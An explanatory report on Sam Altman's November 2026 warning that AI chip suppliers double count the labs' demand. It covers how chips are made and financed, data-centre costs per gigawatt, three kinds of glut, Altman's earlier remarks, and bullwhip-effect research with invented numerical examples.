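# Sam Altman's November 2026 warning of an AI chip glut

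## How AI chips are made, sold and paid for

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is one of the largest users of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. On 16 November 2026, at a conference of the news site Semafor, he said that many companies now make such chips and that many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and a few others. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) quotes him as saying that they are "assuming that we’re going to buy all of their chips". Altman said these buyers will not need everything that every vendor has to sell, though he called the building of data centres itself solid (Constantin, 2026, *‘Heroes have flaws’*). The remark drew notice partly because it came from a customer and partly because AI shares were already falling. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI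 chips, had lost almost 29% of its market value in a month. By late November, The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* named a chip glut as what investors feared.

A surplus can build up at several stages between designing a chip and selling its computing power, and different companies lose money at each stage.

### From a design to a running data centre

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and sell them under their own names, but other companies manufacture them. Broadcom mostly helps other companies develop their own chips. It has worked on Google's TPU since 2016, with Google setting the architecture and Broadcom working out the physical chip, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *阿莫迪，你比张无忌还厉害* (2026). Amazon's own design team, Annapurna Labs, designs its Trainium chip. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models rather than training new ones. Semafor's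 *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) presented it as a sign of OpenAI's lead over other labs in custom hardware. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to get from first design to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory. They think this may be a record for an advanced chip, which usually takes years. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expected only a small prototype deployment by the end of 2026, with real volume arriving between 2027 and 2029.

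TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. It is the dominant foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung is its main rival in making the most advanced chips.

An AI processor also needs a great deal of very fast memory right beside it. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. HBM has become the most expensive component of AI chips. *The finances of AI*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts it at 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. A gigabyte of HBM also takes three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to 虎嗅网's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), so every plant that switches to HBM makes much less memory in total.

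Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also does much of this work. Unusually, Samsung can make the processor, supply the memory and package the two together, which helps explain why Anthropic has been talking to it about a chip of its own.

Server makers mount the finished units in racks. One of Nvidia's current racks holds 72 processors, costs about $4 million and draws roughly 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a conventional server rack, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* by the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). Many older data centres cannot take such racks without extensive refitting. New data centres need liquid cooling, their own substations and high-voltage lines, and the chips bring in no revenue until all of this is working.

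### Who buys, and through whom

Most of the demand for AI chips starts with the AI labs, which develop frontier models but seldom own the hardware they use. As Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out in a March 2026 draft of the same paper, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on this scale alone. They rented hardware from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), and in effect relied on those companies' creditworthiness. The hyperscalers also buy chips for their own products and for thousands of smaller customers.

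Neoclouds are younger firms, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe, that buy AI chips, often with debt, and rent them out. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, steers processors to CoreWeave and Crusoe so that the hyperscalers cannot monopolise computing. 龙 reported Patel's argument in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. This is one analyst's reading of Huang's motives, but it makes commercial sense because Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

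A lab's demand can therefore reach a chip designer in different ways, and Anthropic uses several at once. When its models run on Trainium, Anthropic signs with Amazon, and Amazon decides what to have manufactured. Anthropic's engineers advise on the design but own none of it. Anthropic has ordered Google's TPUs through Broadcom, with an order worth about $21 billion in early 2026. It also uses Nvidia's processors and has committed to using Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI deals directly with Broadcom over Jalapeño and has separate agreements with Nvidia and AMD. The customer in a designer's order book may be a lab, a cloud company, or a neocloud that has a contract with a lab.

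Chip owners pay upfront and recover the cost over several years by renting out the chips or selling AI services. For a long time the biggest owners could pay out of earnings. But capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle more than quadrupled in five years, from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections above $800 billion for 2026, more than their operations bring in. They have to cover the difference with outside finance through leases, joint ventures, private lenders and bonds backed by data centres. Sometimes a supplier backs a customer with its own credit, as Nvidia did with a guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

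### How far ahead everyone has to plan

An advanced chip takes about three months to make in the foundry, and about half a year in total with packaging, testing and assembly. Waiting for a place in the queue can take much longer. In autumn 2026 Coherent, which makes optical parts that connect AI chips, said it was nearly booked out for 2027 and customers were reserving 2028, while Micron had commitments for more than three-quarters of its shipments for the fiscal year to August 2027, as Duprey noted. A buyer who had not reserved by then could wait more than a year for some parts.

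New capacity takes even longer. An advanced chip factory takes two to four years or more, according to 虎嗅网. A memory plant needs the same kind of clean room and much of the same equipment, and as a rule of thumb takes two to three years from ground-breaking to volume output. Data centres can go up quickly. xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to gigawatt scale in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Getting electricity to a data centre may take longer. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years, which makes power the limit in many places.

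A company that decides in December 2026 to build a chip factory will get its first output between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, possibly later. Jalapeño was designed in nine months, so the factory may well open to make chips whose design has not yet been started, for AI models that do not yet exist and labs whose revenue plans change every few months. A builder that waits until demand is certain will arrive years late and lose the business to a competitor, but one that relies on a wrong forecast will own a very expensive building with few other uses.

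The forecasts come from the buyers. In 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), Altman explains that when the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips, that supplier could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need and work out roughly how many wafers to plan for. With many suppliers, this calculation is harder.

### The gigawatt as a unit

The industry now states large chip orders in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, and Altman has called a data centre of that size a "tiny city". In October 2025 The Information put the total of OpenAI's supply deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom at 26 gigawatts, without having to count the chips.

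A quantity of electricity is a steadier basis for a plan than a number of chips, because power is scarce and the chip that a supplier delivers in three years will not be the one on sale today. It also tracks cost fairly well. According to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), the brokerage Bernstein found in October 2026 that chips and servers differ widely in price, but that a gigawatt of data centre costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion whichever ones it uses, a spread of about 14%. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was the most expensive, and Jalapeño was near the low end.

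Estimates of the cost per gigawatt are hard to compare because they define a gigawatt differently. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $41 billion for a site that draws one gigawatt in total, cooling included. About five-sixths of that power reaches the computing equipment, enough for some 5,850 of Nvidia's racks, or 420,000 processors. Epoch AI models a data centre that supplies a full gigawatt to the computing equipment, with power for cooling on top, and 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026) gives the initial investment in that model as nearly $38 billion. On Epoch's definition Van Nieuwerburgh's figure would rise to about $49 billion, so the two estimates are further apart than they seem, partly because he prices a newer and more expensive rack. Huang has gone as high as $50 billion, a figure that The Information cites. Around $40 billion is a reasonable working estimate, though the true figure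 could be perhaps a quarter higher. At these prices OpenAI's 26 gigawatts would cost roughly $0.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion, spread over years and many balance sheets.

Epoch's model also turns the initial outlay into a yearly cost, by spreading the price of each item over its expected life and charging for the capital tied up in it:

| One gigawatt of AI data centre | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
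| Servers, including the AI chips | $5.02 billion | 59% |
| Building and cooling | $1.39 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $1.17 billion | 14% |
| Electricity | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Taxes | $0.14 billion | 2% |
| Maintenance | $0.12 billion | 1% |
| Staff, water, substations and land | $0.08 billion | 1% |
| Total | $8.5 billion | 100% |

Servers wear out faster than buildings, so they make up a slightly larger share of a data centre's yearly cost than of its upfront cost. Epoch's figures imply that servers account for about $21 billion of the initial $38 billion, or 55%. Adding networking brings the share to about two-thirds, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for all computing equipment. AI chips and their memory make up most of a server's price, so it is fair to say that about half of a data centre's cost goes on chips.

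Little of that money reaches the factories. In an older Bernstein breakdown, summarised in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, foundries and memory makers each received only 3–4% of the total, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. The memory makers' share must be higher now, after the price rises of the past year. Still, foundries and memory makers have to commit earliest, to the plants that take longest to build, and they have had only a small share of the revenue to offset that risk.

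### Three things called a glut

In this report, a glut is a period when there are more chips, or more capacity to make them, than buyers will take at prices that cover suppliers' costs. The press uses the word for three situations.

One kind of glut is a stock of unsold chips. A designer orders wafers and memory based on a forecast, but the customer then buys less or buys from someone else. Or the customer may want the chips but have no powered building to put them in; Altman mentioned limited data centres alongside limited demand. The designer bears the loss and must cut its price or write the stock off soon, because the next generation of chips will make this one hard to sell.

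If the chip designer sees a shortfall in demand coming, it cancels orders before the chips are made, which leaves factories idle. The foundry and the memory maker then bear the loss, because most of the cost of making chips is the plant itself, which they must pay for whether it runs at full capacity or at half. Memory makers have lost heavily this way before, which has made them cautious about expanding.

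In the last situation, the factories are busy and the chips are sold, paid for and in use, but their owner collects less from them than they cost. Epoch's model shows why such chips would keep running. The owner needs $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt to break even, but only about $0.9 billion of that covers operating costs. The rest is capital already spent. At any revenue between the two figures, the owner loses less by running the chips than by switching them off, so the trouble shows up in rents and loan repayments long before data centres shut down.

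How close the industry is to that line depends heavily on how long a chip stays useful. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost per gigawatt at $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. *Adding It Up*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), found that rentals of three to six months were bringing in around $40 billion a year per gigawatt in October 2026, while contracts of five years or longer paid between a quarter and just under half of that. Even the lowest of these, at about $10 billion, would cover Epoch's central cost estimate, but not the cost of chips that are obsolete after three years. A neocloud that borrows at high interest also needs more income to cover its costs than the hyperscaler in Epoch's model. Short-term rents can also change quickly. By the end of November, Parekh's *AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had handed back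 rented chips and SpaceX had cut its rent for one type of Nvidia processor by more than a quarter.

Any of these can happen alone. A designer whose chips nobody prefers may have unsold stock while its competitor is sold out, and Altman's remark would fit that case. One can also lead to another. When rents fall below cost, owners stop ordering, and designers are left with stock and cut their own orders. The foundries and memory makers then lose work just as the plants they approved two to four years earlier begin to open.

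## What Altman said about chip supply

### The answer of 16 November

Altman gave the warning in one answer during an interview mostly about other topics. The journalist Reed Albergotti interviewed him on stage in Menlo Park, California, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and much of the press coverage led with Huang. Chips came up because a South Korean newspaper had reported five days before the interview that Altman had spoken to Samsung executives about double counting, where more than one supplier includes the same final demand in its sales plans. Constantin presents the answer as Altman's explanation of those remarks.

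格隆汇 published a longer version of Altman's answer in Chinese than Duprey quotes in English. In it, Altman agrees with the question ("Right") and says demand was easier to tally when there was a single supplier. Now, he says, there are "many people making chips" and counting on the same few customers. The South Korean site iNews24 (2026) gives AMD, Google and Cerebras as examples of the newer suppliers, but Altman names none in either version.

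Altman then said that OpenAI has "some limited amount of demand and data centers", yet the chip makers are "all talking to the silicon supply chain" as if it would buy everything they make. These talks matter most for a possible glut because they involve the foundries and memory makers, which have to commit earliest. A chip designer that overestimates demand hurts only its own shareholders if it doesn't pass that estimate on to suppliers, but once five designers have each reserved wafers for the same customer, the foundry has a problem too.

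In 格隆汇's version, Altman ends by calling both demand and data-centre construction solid, and says OpenAI cannot buy every supplier's full output and does not need to. Elsewhere in the interview, he said revenue and demand for AI were growing so strongly that the industry would be fine.

Altman gave no figures or date, and he did not say that OpenAI would cut or cancel any order. Duprey describes Altman's concern as whether supply and demand will match over shorter periods, but Altman does not mention time in the quoted remarks. He had distinguished between the short and long term two weeks earlier, in South Korea.

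### The Samsung meeting

On 31 October 2026, Altman held a closed meeting with about 50 presidents of Samsung companies, from electronics to finance and biotechnology, at the group's training institute in Yongin. Financial News, which obtained notes of the questions and answers, reported the meeting in *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼* (2026).

Altman was asked whether demand for AI, memory and data centres might level off or slow down over the next five to ten years. He said there would be ups and downs in the short term. He mentioned the year's debate about a neocloud bubble and said demand had been double counted. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were really driving large increases, he said, so a supply shock and an unsettled period could follow. In the long term he expected demand to grow enormously, as AI writes software to order and is used in robots, spacecraft and scientific research. He supported this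 with figures on how much the heaviest users now consume.

When asked about the biggest bottleneck, Altman listed the supply chain, financing, AI safety and public acceptance, and how fast businesses change. He said the chip supply chain and data-centre infrastructure would be the greatest limits over the next few years, and that the supply chain needed more investment.

These are notes, not a recording, and they are in Korean, while Altman presumably spoke English, so their exact wording deserves little weight. "Supply shock" usually means a sudden loss of supply, but here it seems to mean an unexpected excess, since he had just said that much of the apparent demand was not real. The notes leave this unclear. The report's main point is better supported, because Altman had a chance to dispute it on 16 November and instead explained what he had meant by double counting. His claim about the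 only two sources of large growth and his warning of an unsettled period still rest on the notes alone.

He also seems to have blamed different companies on the two occasions. He raised double counting in connection with neoclouds at Samsung and with chip makers at Semafor. Both kinds of double counting could be happening, but they would hurt different companies. Amprazis (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Samsung publicly responded to the neocloud version on 18 November, saying that it saw no bubble and that independent neoclouds made up only 8% of the market.

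Altman's claim that only two companies are adding much demand is a strong one, because the hyperscalers also buy many chips for their own products and their smaller customers. He may have meant that this demand is growing steadily while OpenAI and Anthropic account for the sudden increases. The two labs also rent much of their hardware, so their share of final demand is larger than their share of orders. But one of the two companies is his own, and Financial News reports no figures from him on this point.

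### The word "glut"

Altman said that the suppliers' expectations add up to more than their customers will buy. Neither Duprey's English quotation nor 格隆汇's Chinese version of the Semafor answer contains the word "glut" or an equivalent. A glut would follow only if the suppliers spent money based on those expectations. That may well happen, and it is a natural worry for anyone who owns shares in a memory maker, but Altman did not predict it on that stage.

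Several headlines changed Altman's claim. Duprey's article is titled *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI Growth*, although Altman was talking about how chip makers plan their sales and described demand for data centres as solid. Its opening summary also names Nvidia and AMD among the companies counting on the labs, though Altman had not named them. Amprazis, writing in Greek, says in his headline that double counting threatens the market with turmoil, and in his text that suppliers count the same buyers two and three times. In its headline on the Samsung meeting, Financial News had Altman conceding the case for a short-term AI bubble, balanced by an explosion of demand in the long run. In the notes, he conceded only ups and downs, and double counting.

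Altman was talking about suppliers' combined expectations. Each supplier could have a reasonable estimate of OpenAI's total purchases and still be wrong about its own share. 格隆汇 came closer to this with a headline saying that chip makers overestimate OpenAI's demand, though that can sound as if OpenAI needs less than it used to.

### Too many orders and too few chips

Altman told his hosts at Samsung that demand had been overcounted, but also that they should invest more because chips would be the main limit for years. These statements can be consistent because sales plans and factory output are different quantities.

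In an invented example, the labs want 10 gigawatts of new AI chips in a given year, and three designers each plan to sell them 8. The plans add up to 24 gigawatts, 14 more than the labs want, because the designers are counting some of the same demand. If the foundries and memory makers could supply parts for only 9 gigawatts, every chip would be sold and the labs would still be one gigawatt short. If the foundries and memory makers had instead believed the designers and built enough capacity for 24, 14 gigawatts of it would sit idle when the new plants opened.

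So double counting does limited harm as long as factories are the bottleneck. It makes the queue look longer than it is, and it may push up prices as designers compete for places in it. The serious losses come later, if somebody builds enough capacity to fill the whole queue. Altman could consistently believe that the supply chain needs to grow from 9 to 10, or to 15 for the year after, and that growing to 24 would be a mistake.

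Long construction times also help reconcile the two statements. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that "cycle times are much longer" in hardware than in AI research. A memory plant that Samsung approved the day after Altman's visit would come too late to relieve a shortage or cause a surplus in 2027. Any near-term trouble would have to start elsewhere, perhaps with neoclouds that cannot pay for their orders or a designer whose chips the labs don't buy.

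The claims are therefore compatible, but still hard to act on. A memory maker in Samsung's position has heard from its customer that forecasts are inflated and that it should build more anyway. To follow this advice, it needs to know which part of the demand is real. Altman said, in effect, that the real part is OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Samsung does not have to rely on his word, since it can ask for orders that the buyer must pay for even if it no longer wants the chips.

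### What he had said before

For most of his time running OpenAI, Altman complained that chips were scarce. In 2023 he said few customers could use a version of GPT-4 that handled longer texts because of a shortage of GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes, according to an account cited by Fortune (2023). The next year he sought investors for a huge project to build chip factories. Fortune (2024), citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, put the sum at $5 trillion to $7 trillion, larger than the whole semiconductor industry.

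Altman began talking about excess once the money had come in. In August 2025, he acknowledged that AI might be in a bubble but also predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

Altman himself used the word "glut" at the end of October 2025, in a joint podcast interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The interviewer had just quoted Huang as seeing almost no chance of surplus computing power within two to three years. Altman replied that a glut would come "for sure", probably several times, though he and Nadella could not say whether it was two or three years away or five or six. He mentioned people's tendency towards bubbles and a supply chain so complex that odd things get built. He also said that technology could change unexpectedly. A very cheap new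 source of energy, he said, would hurt everyone with a long contract for the old kind, and the cost of running AI at a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of about 40 a year.

At a summit hosted by the network equipment maker Cisco on 3 February 2026, Altman was comfortable with an estimate of $5 trillion for the world's AI infrastructure but thought there could be temporary gluts on the way. When Cisco's president asked him about possible setbacks, he also named "some sort of global destabilisation, mega supply chain disruption", as The National (2026) reported. He had reason to think about suppliers that week, because several outlets had suggested that Nvidia was having second thoughts about a $100 billion partnership with OpenAI.

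By summer, Altman regretted buying too little computing power. In an interview summarised in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), he said OpenAI had "badly undershot" its needs and blamed himself for underinvesting after he "got psyched out by the financial markets". OpenAI had closed its video business, Sora, to free up computing power for coding, although he thought Sora would have been very successful.

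Two summaries by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) don't give a date or name the interview they came from. In *Altman：算力需求再旺，也撑不起这样的疯狂扩张*, he says that clear demand and profits support his own investment in computing, while some neoclouds plan enormous capacity without enough revenue or buyers. He says the whole industry could suffer if that spreads and causes economic trouble. His warning to Samsung in Yongin was similar, but it concerned customers who had been counted twice rather than a lack of customers.

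In the other 华尔街见闻 summary, *AI算力过剩，只会发生在这三种情况下*, Altman says that computing power could exceed demand in two years, but the summary is undated, so it is unclear when the two years began. He sees two ways this could happen. Models might become so capable and efficient that they can do far more than people have any use for, or further scaling might hit a limit, so that costs stop falling and new uses never become affordable. In his view, both depend on price. He had made the same point with Nadella in 2025, when he compared computing power to energy. He said that demand only makes sense at a given price, and that if the price of AI fell to a hundredth, use would rise by much more than a hundred times. On this view, there would always be uses for cheaper chips, though lower prices would help people who use AI more than a supplier that built its factory expecting the old price.

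Altman's November 2026 warning was consistent with what he had been saying for a year, that there would be gluts along a rising path. On 18 November, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said much the same about share prices: valuations might go up and down, but the overall trend would be strong (Constantin, 2026, *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’*). The new element was double counting, which can produce a surplus even if everybody estimates the labs' total demand correctly. His earlier explanations mostly needed something to surprise the forecasters, whether a cheap energy source, a technical limit or a financial panic.

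### What he can know and what he stands to gain

Osmonbekov (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so this would pay for just under six gigawatts, or fewer once data centre owners take their profit.

It is uncertain how much of the world's demand that represents. *The OpenAI Bubble*, an article in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI boom, estimates that OpenAI accounts for more than half of global spending on AI computing. That cannot be right for chips, because Nvidia alone took in $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026, nearly twice OpenAI's budget for the year. It might hold for a much narrower category, such as the rent that AI developers pay for data centres. The article also cites better evidence, a disclosure in which Nvidia estimated that one "AI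 research and deployment company" had brought it a "meaningful amount" of revenue in a single quarter by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but the newsletter takes it to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

From this position Altman knows what OpenAI has ordered, what it has only discussed, and what each chip maker is offering. He also sees usage of OpenAI's products before anyone outside the company does. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists "visibility into demand" among the things the company gains as more people adopt AI. So there is little reason to doubt him when he says that OpenAI will not buy every supplier's full output, especially as he has a large say in the decision.

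Altman is less well placed to know what AMD has told TSMC, or what Anthropic has promised the same suppliers. He may hear a good deal from foundries and memory makers that want his business, but he has not said how he knows what other companies assume. His record on OpenAI's own needs is also mixed. A few months before he warned suppliers against expecting too much from the company, he admitted that he had bought far too little for its needs. Suppliers have some excuse for planning above what he tells them if even the best-informed buyer can underestimate its own demand by that much.

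OpenAI's own announcements also gave chip makers reason to expect it to buy on an extraordinary scale. In October 2025, the month its supply deals reached 26 gigawatts, Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over four or five years. That is $280 billion to $350 billion a year, roughly six or seven times the budget for 2026. Since then OpenAI has signed a long-term contract with Cerebras for more than $10 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026). OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip will also take over work that another vendor's chips might have done. In his answer, Altman did not mention OpenAI's part in raising chip makers' expectations.

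Altman has a clear financial interest in cheaper chips. When a Samsung president asked whether heavy investment was putting pressure on profits, he replied that this was the key point. He said that with cheaper infrastructure than any other company, OpenAI could beat its competitors by selling tokens (the units by which AI use is billed) at a low margin and in high volume. Cheaper chips and memory would directly support that plan. He has also publicly urged TSMC to build more capacity, which Notebookcheck described as a market signal from one of the largest buyers. If Samsung or TSMC builds too much, it is left with idle capacity, and OpenAI probably pays less for its next order.

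Neoclouds, including those OpenAI rents from, compete with it for chips, electricity and loans. A memory maker that starts to doubt the neoclouds' orders has a reason to supply OpenAI first. Samsung was especially useful to persuade. 虎嗅网 reported that Samsung's talks with OpenAI about a custom chip had stalled by early June 2026. Samsung had joined Anthropic's funding round in May, and by July it was discussing a chip with Anthropic instead. Altman therefore had good commercial reasons to fly to South Korea for two days, whatever he believed about the market.

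Still, these motives do not predict what he said very well. A buyer who wanted chip makers to overbuild would tell them that demand had no limit, but on 16 November Altman told them the opposite. He also named Anthropic, his closest competitor, as the other source of real demand. Talk of overcounted orders does not obviously help OpenAI either, since it expects to go public one day and took $30 billion from Nvidia this year.

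Altman could have a selfish reason for each remark. The warning might win better terms from nervous vendors this year, and the call for investment might bring prices down in 2029. But because self-interest could explain both remarks, it does not help determine whether either is true. His interests are a reason to give less weight to claims that he cannot check himself and would profit from if suppliers believed them, most clearly his statement that nobody except OpenAI and Anthropic is adding much to demand.

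## How the same demand comes to be counted more than once

Economists described the problem Altman raised long before AI chips existed. A company several steps away from the final customer usually sees only the orders of the company next to it, and those orders can rise and fall much more than the customer's use. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces discussion of this problem to 1924. It is now called the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist becomes a large movement at the far end of a whip.

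### Why orders swing more than sales

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, gave what became the standard explanation. They begin with a shop that can always get more stock after a fixed delay, pays no fee for placing an order, always pays the same price and has no reason to change its forecast. Each week the shop orders what it sold the week before, so its orders vary no more than its sales. If any of these four conditions fails, its orders vary more than its sales.

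If supply is limited, buyers order more than they need to make sure they get enough. If each order carries a fixed cost, they order less often and in larger batches. If prices change, they stock up when the price is low and then buy nothing for a while. And if they use recent sales to forecast future ones, they respond to a good week by ordering enough both to replace what they sold and to build up stock for the higher sales they now expect. All four behaviours have plausible counterparts in AI chips. For instance, a lab or cloud company orders for a whole data centre at a time, and anyone who expects memory prices to keep rising has a reason to buy early.

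Lee and colleagues work out the forecasting effect exactly. In their model, sales in each period equal a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous period's sales, plus a random shock. If delivery takes L periods, the order that minimises the shop's costs is:

order = latest sales + [ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1)) / (1 − ρ)] × (latest change in sales)

The multiplier in square brackets grows with the delivery time. If ρ is 0.8 and delivery takes two quarters, about as long as a finished AI chip needs, the multiplier is 1.95. The shop then orders about 130 when sales rise from 100 to 110, and only about 80 if they fall back to 100. With immediate delivery, the two orders would be 118 and 92. In the model, the shop can return surplus stock free of charge, which chip buyers can seldom do, but this matters only if sales drop so far that the formula gives a negative order.

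The supplier treats the shop's orders as its own demand and makes the same calculation, so the swings grow at each step up the chain. This pattern appears every time people play the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players run the stages of a beer supply chain and see only their neighbour's orders. The management scholar John Sterman blamed the players, who tend to forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues accept that such mistakes contribute, but they prove that players who make none would produce swings too. Training planners better will therefore not fix swings that come from sensible responses to poor information.

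Strictly speaking, the bullwhip effect describes swings in orders, not their average level. Orders are too high when demand is rising and too low when it slows. The effect can still cause a glut, because a factory approved during the upswing remains afterwards.

### Why buyers order too much in a shortage

Shortages matter most for Altman's warning because chips have been scarce for most of the AI boom. Lee and colleagues model a manufacturer that cannot fill every order and divides its supply in proportion to the size of each customer's order.

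In a hypothetical case, four buyers each need 10 units and the factory can make 20. If all four order what they need, each gets 5. If one orders 30 while the others still order 10, it gets the 10 it needs and the others get 3.3 each. The others can anticipate this, so they order 30 too. Each buyer again gets 5, but the factory now has orders for 120 units, three times the real need.

In the model, buyers limit their orders because the factory might make more than expected, and they would then have to keep what they ordered. Free cancellation removes that risk. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers by the same three researchers, describes how computer makers in the 1980s ordered the same memory chips from several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular laser printer, its managers could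 not tell real orders from phantom ones until the rationing ended and many resellers cancelled. By then, the company had spent millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity.

Duplicate orders can lead a supplier to build too little as well as too much, according to a model by Erica Plambeck and Mor Armony that MHL News reported on. A supplier that doesn't know about the duplicates overestimates how many customers it has, but it also takes the many cancellations as a sign that its customers are impatient. These mistakes can partly offset each other for a while, but if demand stays steady, the supplier eventually ends up with too much capacity.

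### What tests in the chip industry found

Researchers usually measure the effect by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of its sales. *Cash-Flow Bullwhip Effect in the Semiconductor Industry* finds an average ratio of 2.77 for 238 chip companies between 2010 and 2020. Variance is a squared quantity, so orders swung about 1.7 times as widely as sales. The ratio was higher at companies whose supplies took longer to arrive, as the theory predicts, and lower at larger companies.

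The effect looks milder in the economy as a whole. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, found that amplification at US public companies averaged 15.8% of the variability of demand. About a third of the companies showed none, and the average fell by a third between 1974–94 and 1995–2008. They measured amplification differently, so the two results can't be compared directly, but chips seem to be among the worse cases.

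Simulations produce much larger numbers. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, modelled a chip supply chain with four stages and found that the variance of orders at the top was 427 times that of final demand. The foundry stage alone multiplied it by about ten. But the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155 depending on whether the model ran on artificial demand or on the industry's real sales, so the simulation is of little use for estimating how large the effect is in the actual industry. It is still good evidence that amplification compounds from stage to stage and rises steeply with the foundry's delivery time.

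The most useful study for Altman's claim is about forecasts that buyers never turned into purchases. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) followed just over 3,000 orders that one of the largest chip manufacturers placed with 78 makers of factory equipment between September 1999 and July 2001. The manufacturer sent out non-binding "soft orders", sometimes two years or more ahead. It usually placed a firm order, which it had to pay for, only three to six months before delivery. The equipment took longer than that to build, so a supplier had to start work before the order was firm or deliver late.

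Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm, so building equipment for every soft order would have produced nearly twice as much as the manufacturer bought. Some of the rest must have been honest changes of plan, since the dot-com boom collapsed during those two years. But Terwiesch and colleagues also found signs of retaliation on both sides. Suppliers delivered later after the manufacturer had cancelled many orders, particularly when the industry was busy, and the manufacturer cancelled more often with suppliers that had been late. The study covered one very powerful buyer, and another might behave better or worse.

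### Three routes to double counting

In all these cases, buyers exaggerate their demand. Altman described an overcount that can happen even when buyers don't exaggerate, because sellers each expect too large a share of the same customer's business. This can happen in at least three ways.

Several chip designers have overlapping sales plans. Each plans to win a large part of the same lab's business, because a designer that prepares for a small share won't have enough chips if it wins a large one. Neoclouds' plans can overlap too. If a lab asks three of them to quote for the same gigawatt, each may count it when deciding how many chips to buy.

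The chip designers take their plans to the same foundry, TSMC, and the same three memory makers. A supplier that adds the plans together as if none of the demand overlapped will prepare for demand that doesn't exist. The designers can make this worse by asking two memory makers for the same memory. TSMC is in the best position to notice the overlap because it makes almost all AI chips and so sees nearly every designer's plan, while each memory maker sees only the requests it receives.

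Several companies can announce the same demand. A lab announces a new data centre, the cloud company that will run it reports a large contract, and the chip designer announces a large order. All three statements can be true, but someone who adds them up will count one data centre three times. Anthropic's order for Google's TPUs through Broadcom could appear in all three companies' figures in this way. The designer still orders the chips only once, so the manufacturer need not be misled. Repeated announcements are more likely to mislead investors and journalists, although inflated totals can also make it easier to raise money for more building.

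### An invented example

Suppose that AI labs will need 20 gigawatts of chips in a given year. Four chip designers expect to supply 40%, 35%, 30% and 25% of that, or 8, 7, 6 and 5 gigawatts. Each share looks plausible on its own, but together they add up to 130%, or 26 gigawatts. Each designer then asks memory and packaging companies for 10% more than it expects to need, in case of delays or faulty parts. Companies that take these requests at face value plan for 28.6 gigawatts, 43% more than the labs need.

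What happens next depends on how much the factories can make and how fast demand grows:

| Invented case | Labs need | Suppliers can make | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers build for every request | 20 GW | 28.6 GW | 8.6 GW |
| Factories can make only 22 GW | 20 GW | 22 GW | 2 GW at most |
| Demand grows 30% while suppliers build | 26 GW | 28.6 GW | 2.6 GW |
| Demand grows 43% while suppliers build | 28.6 GW | 28.6 GW | None |

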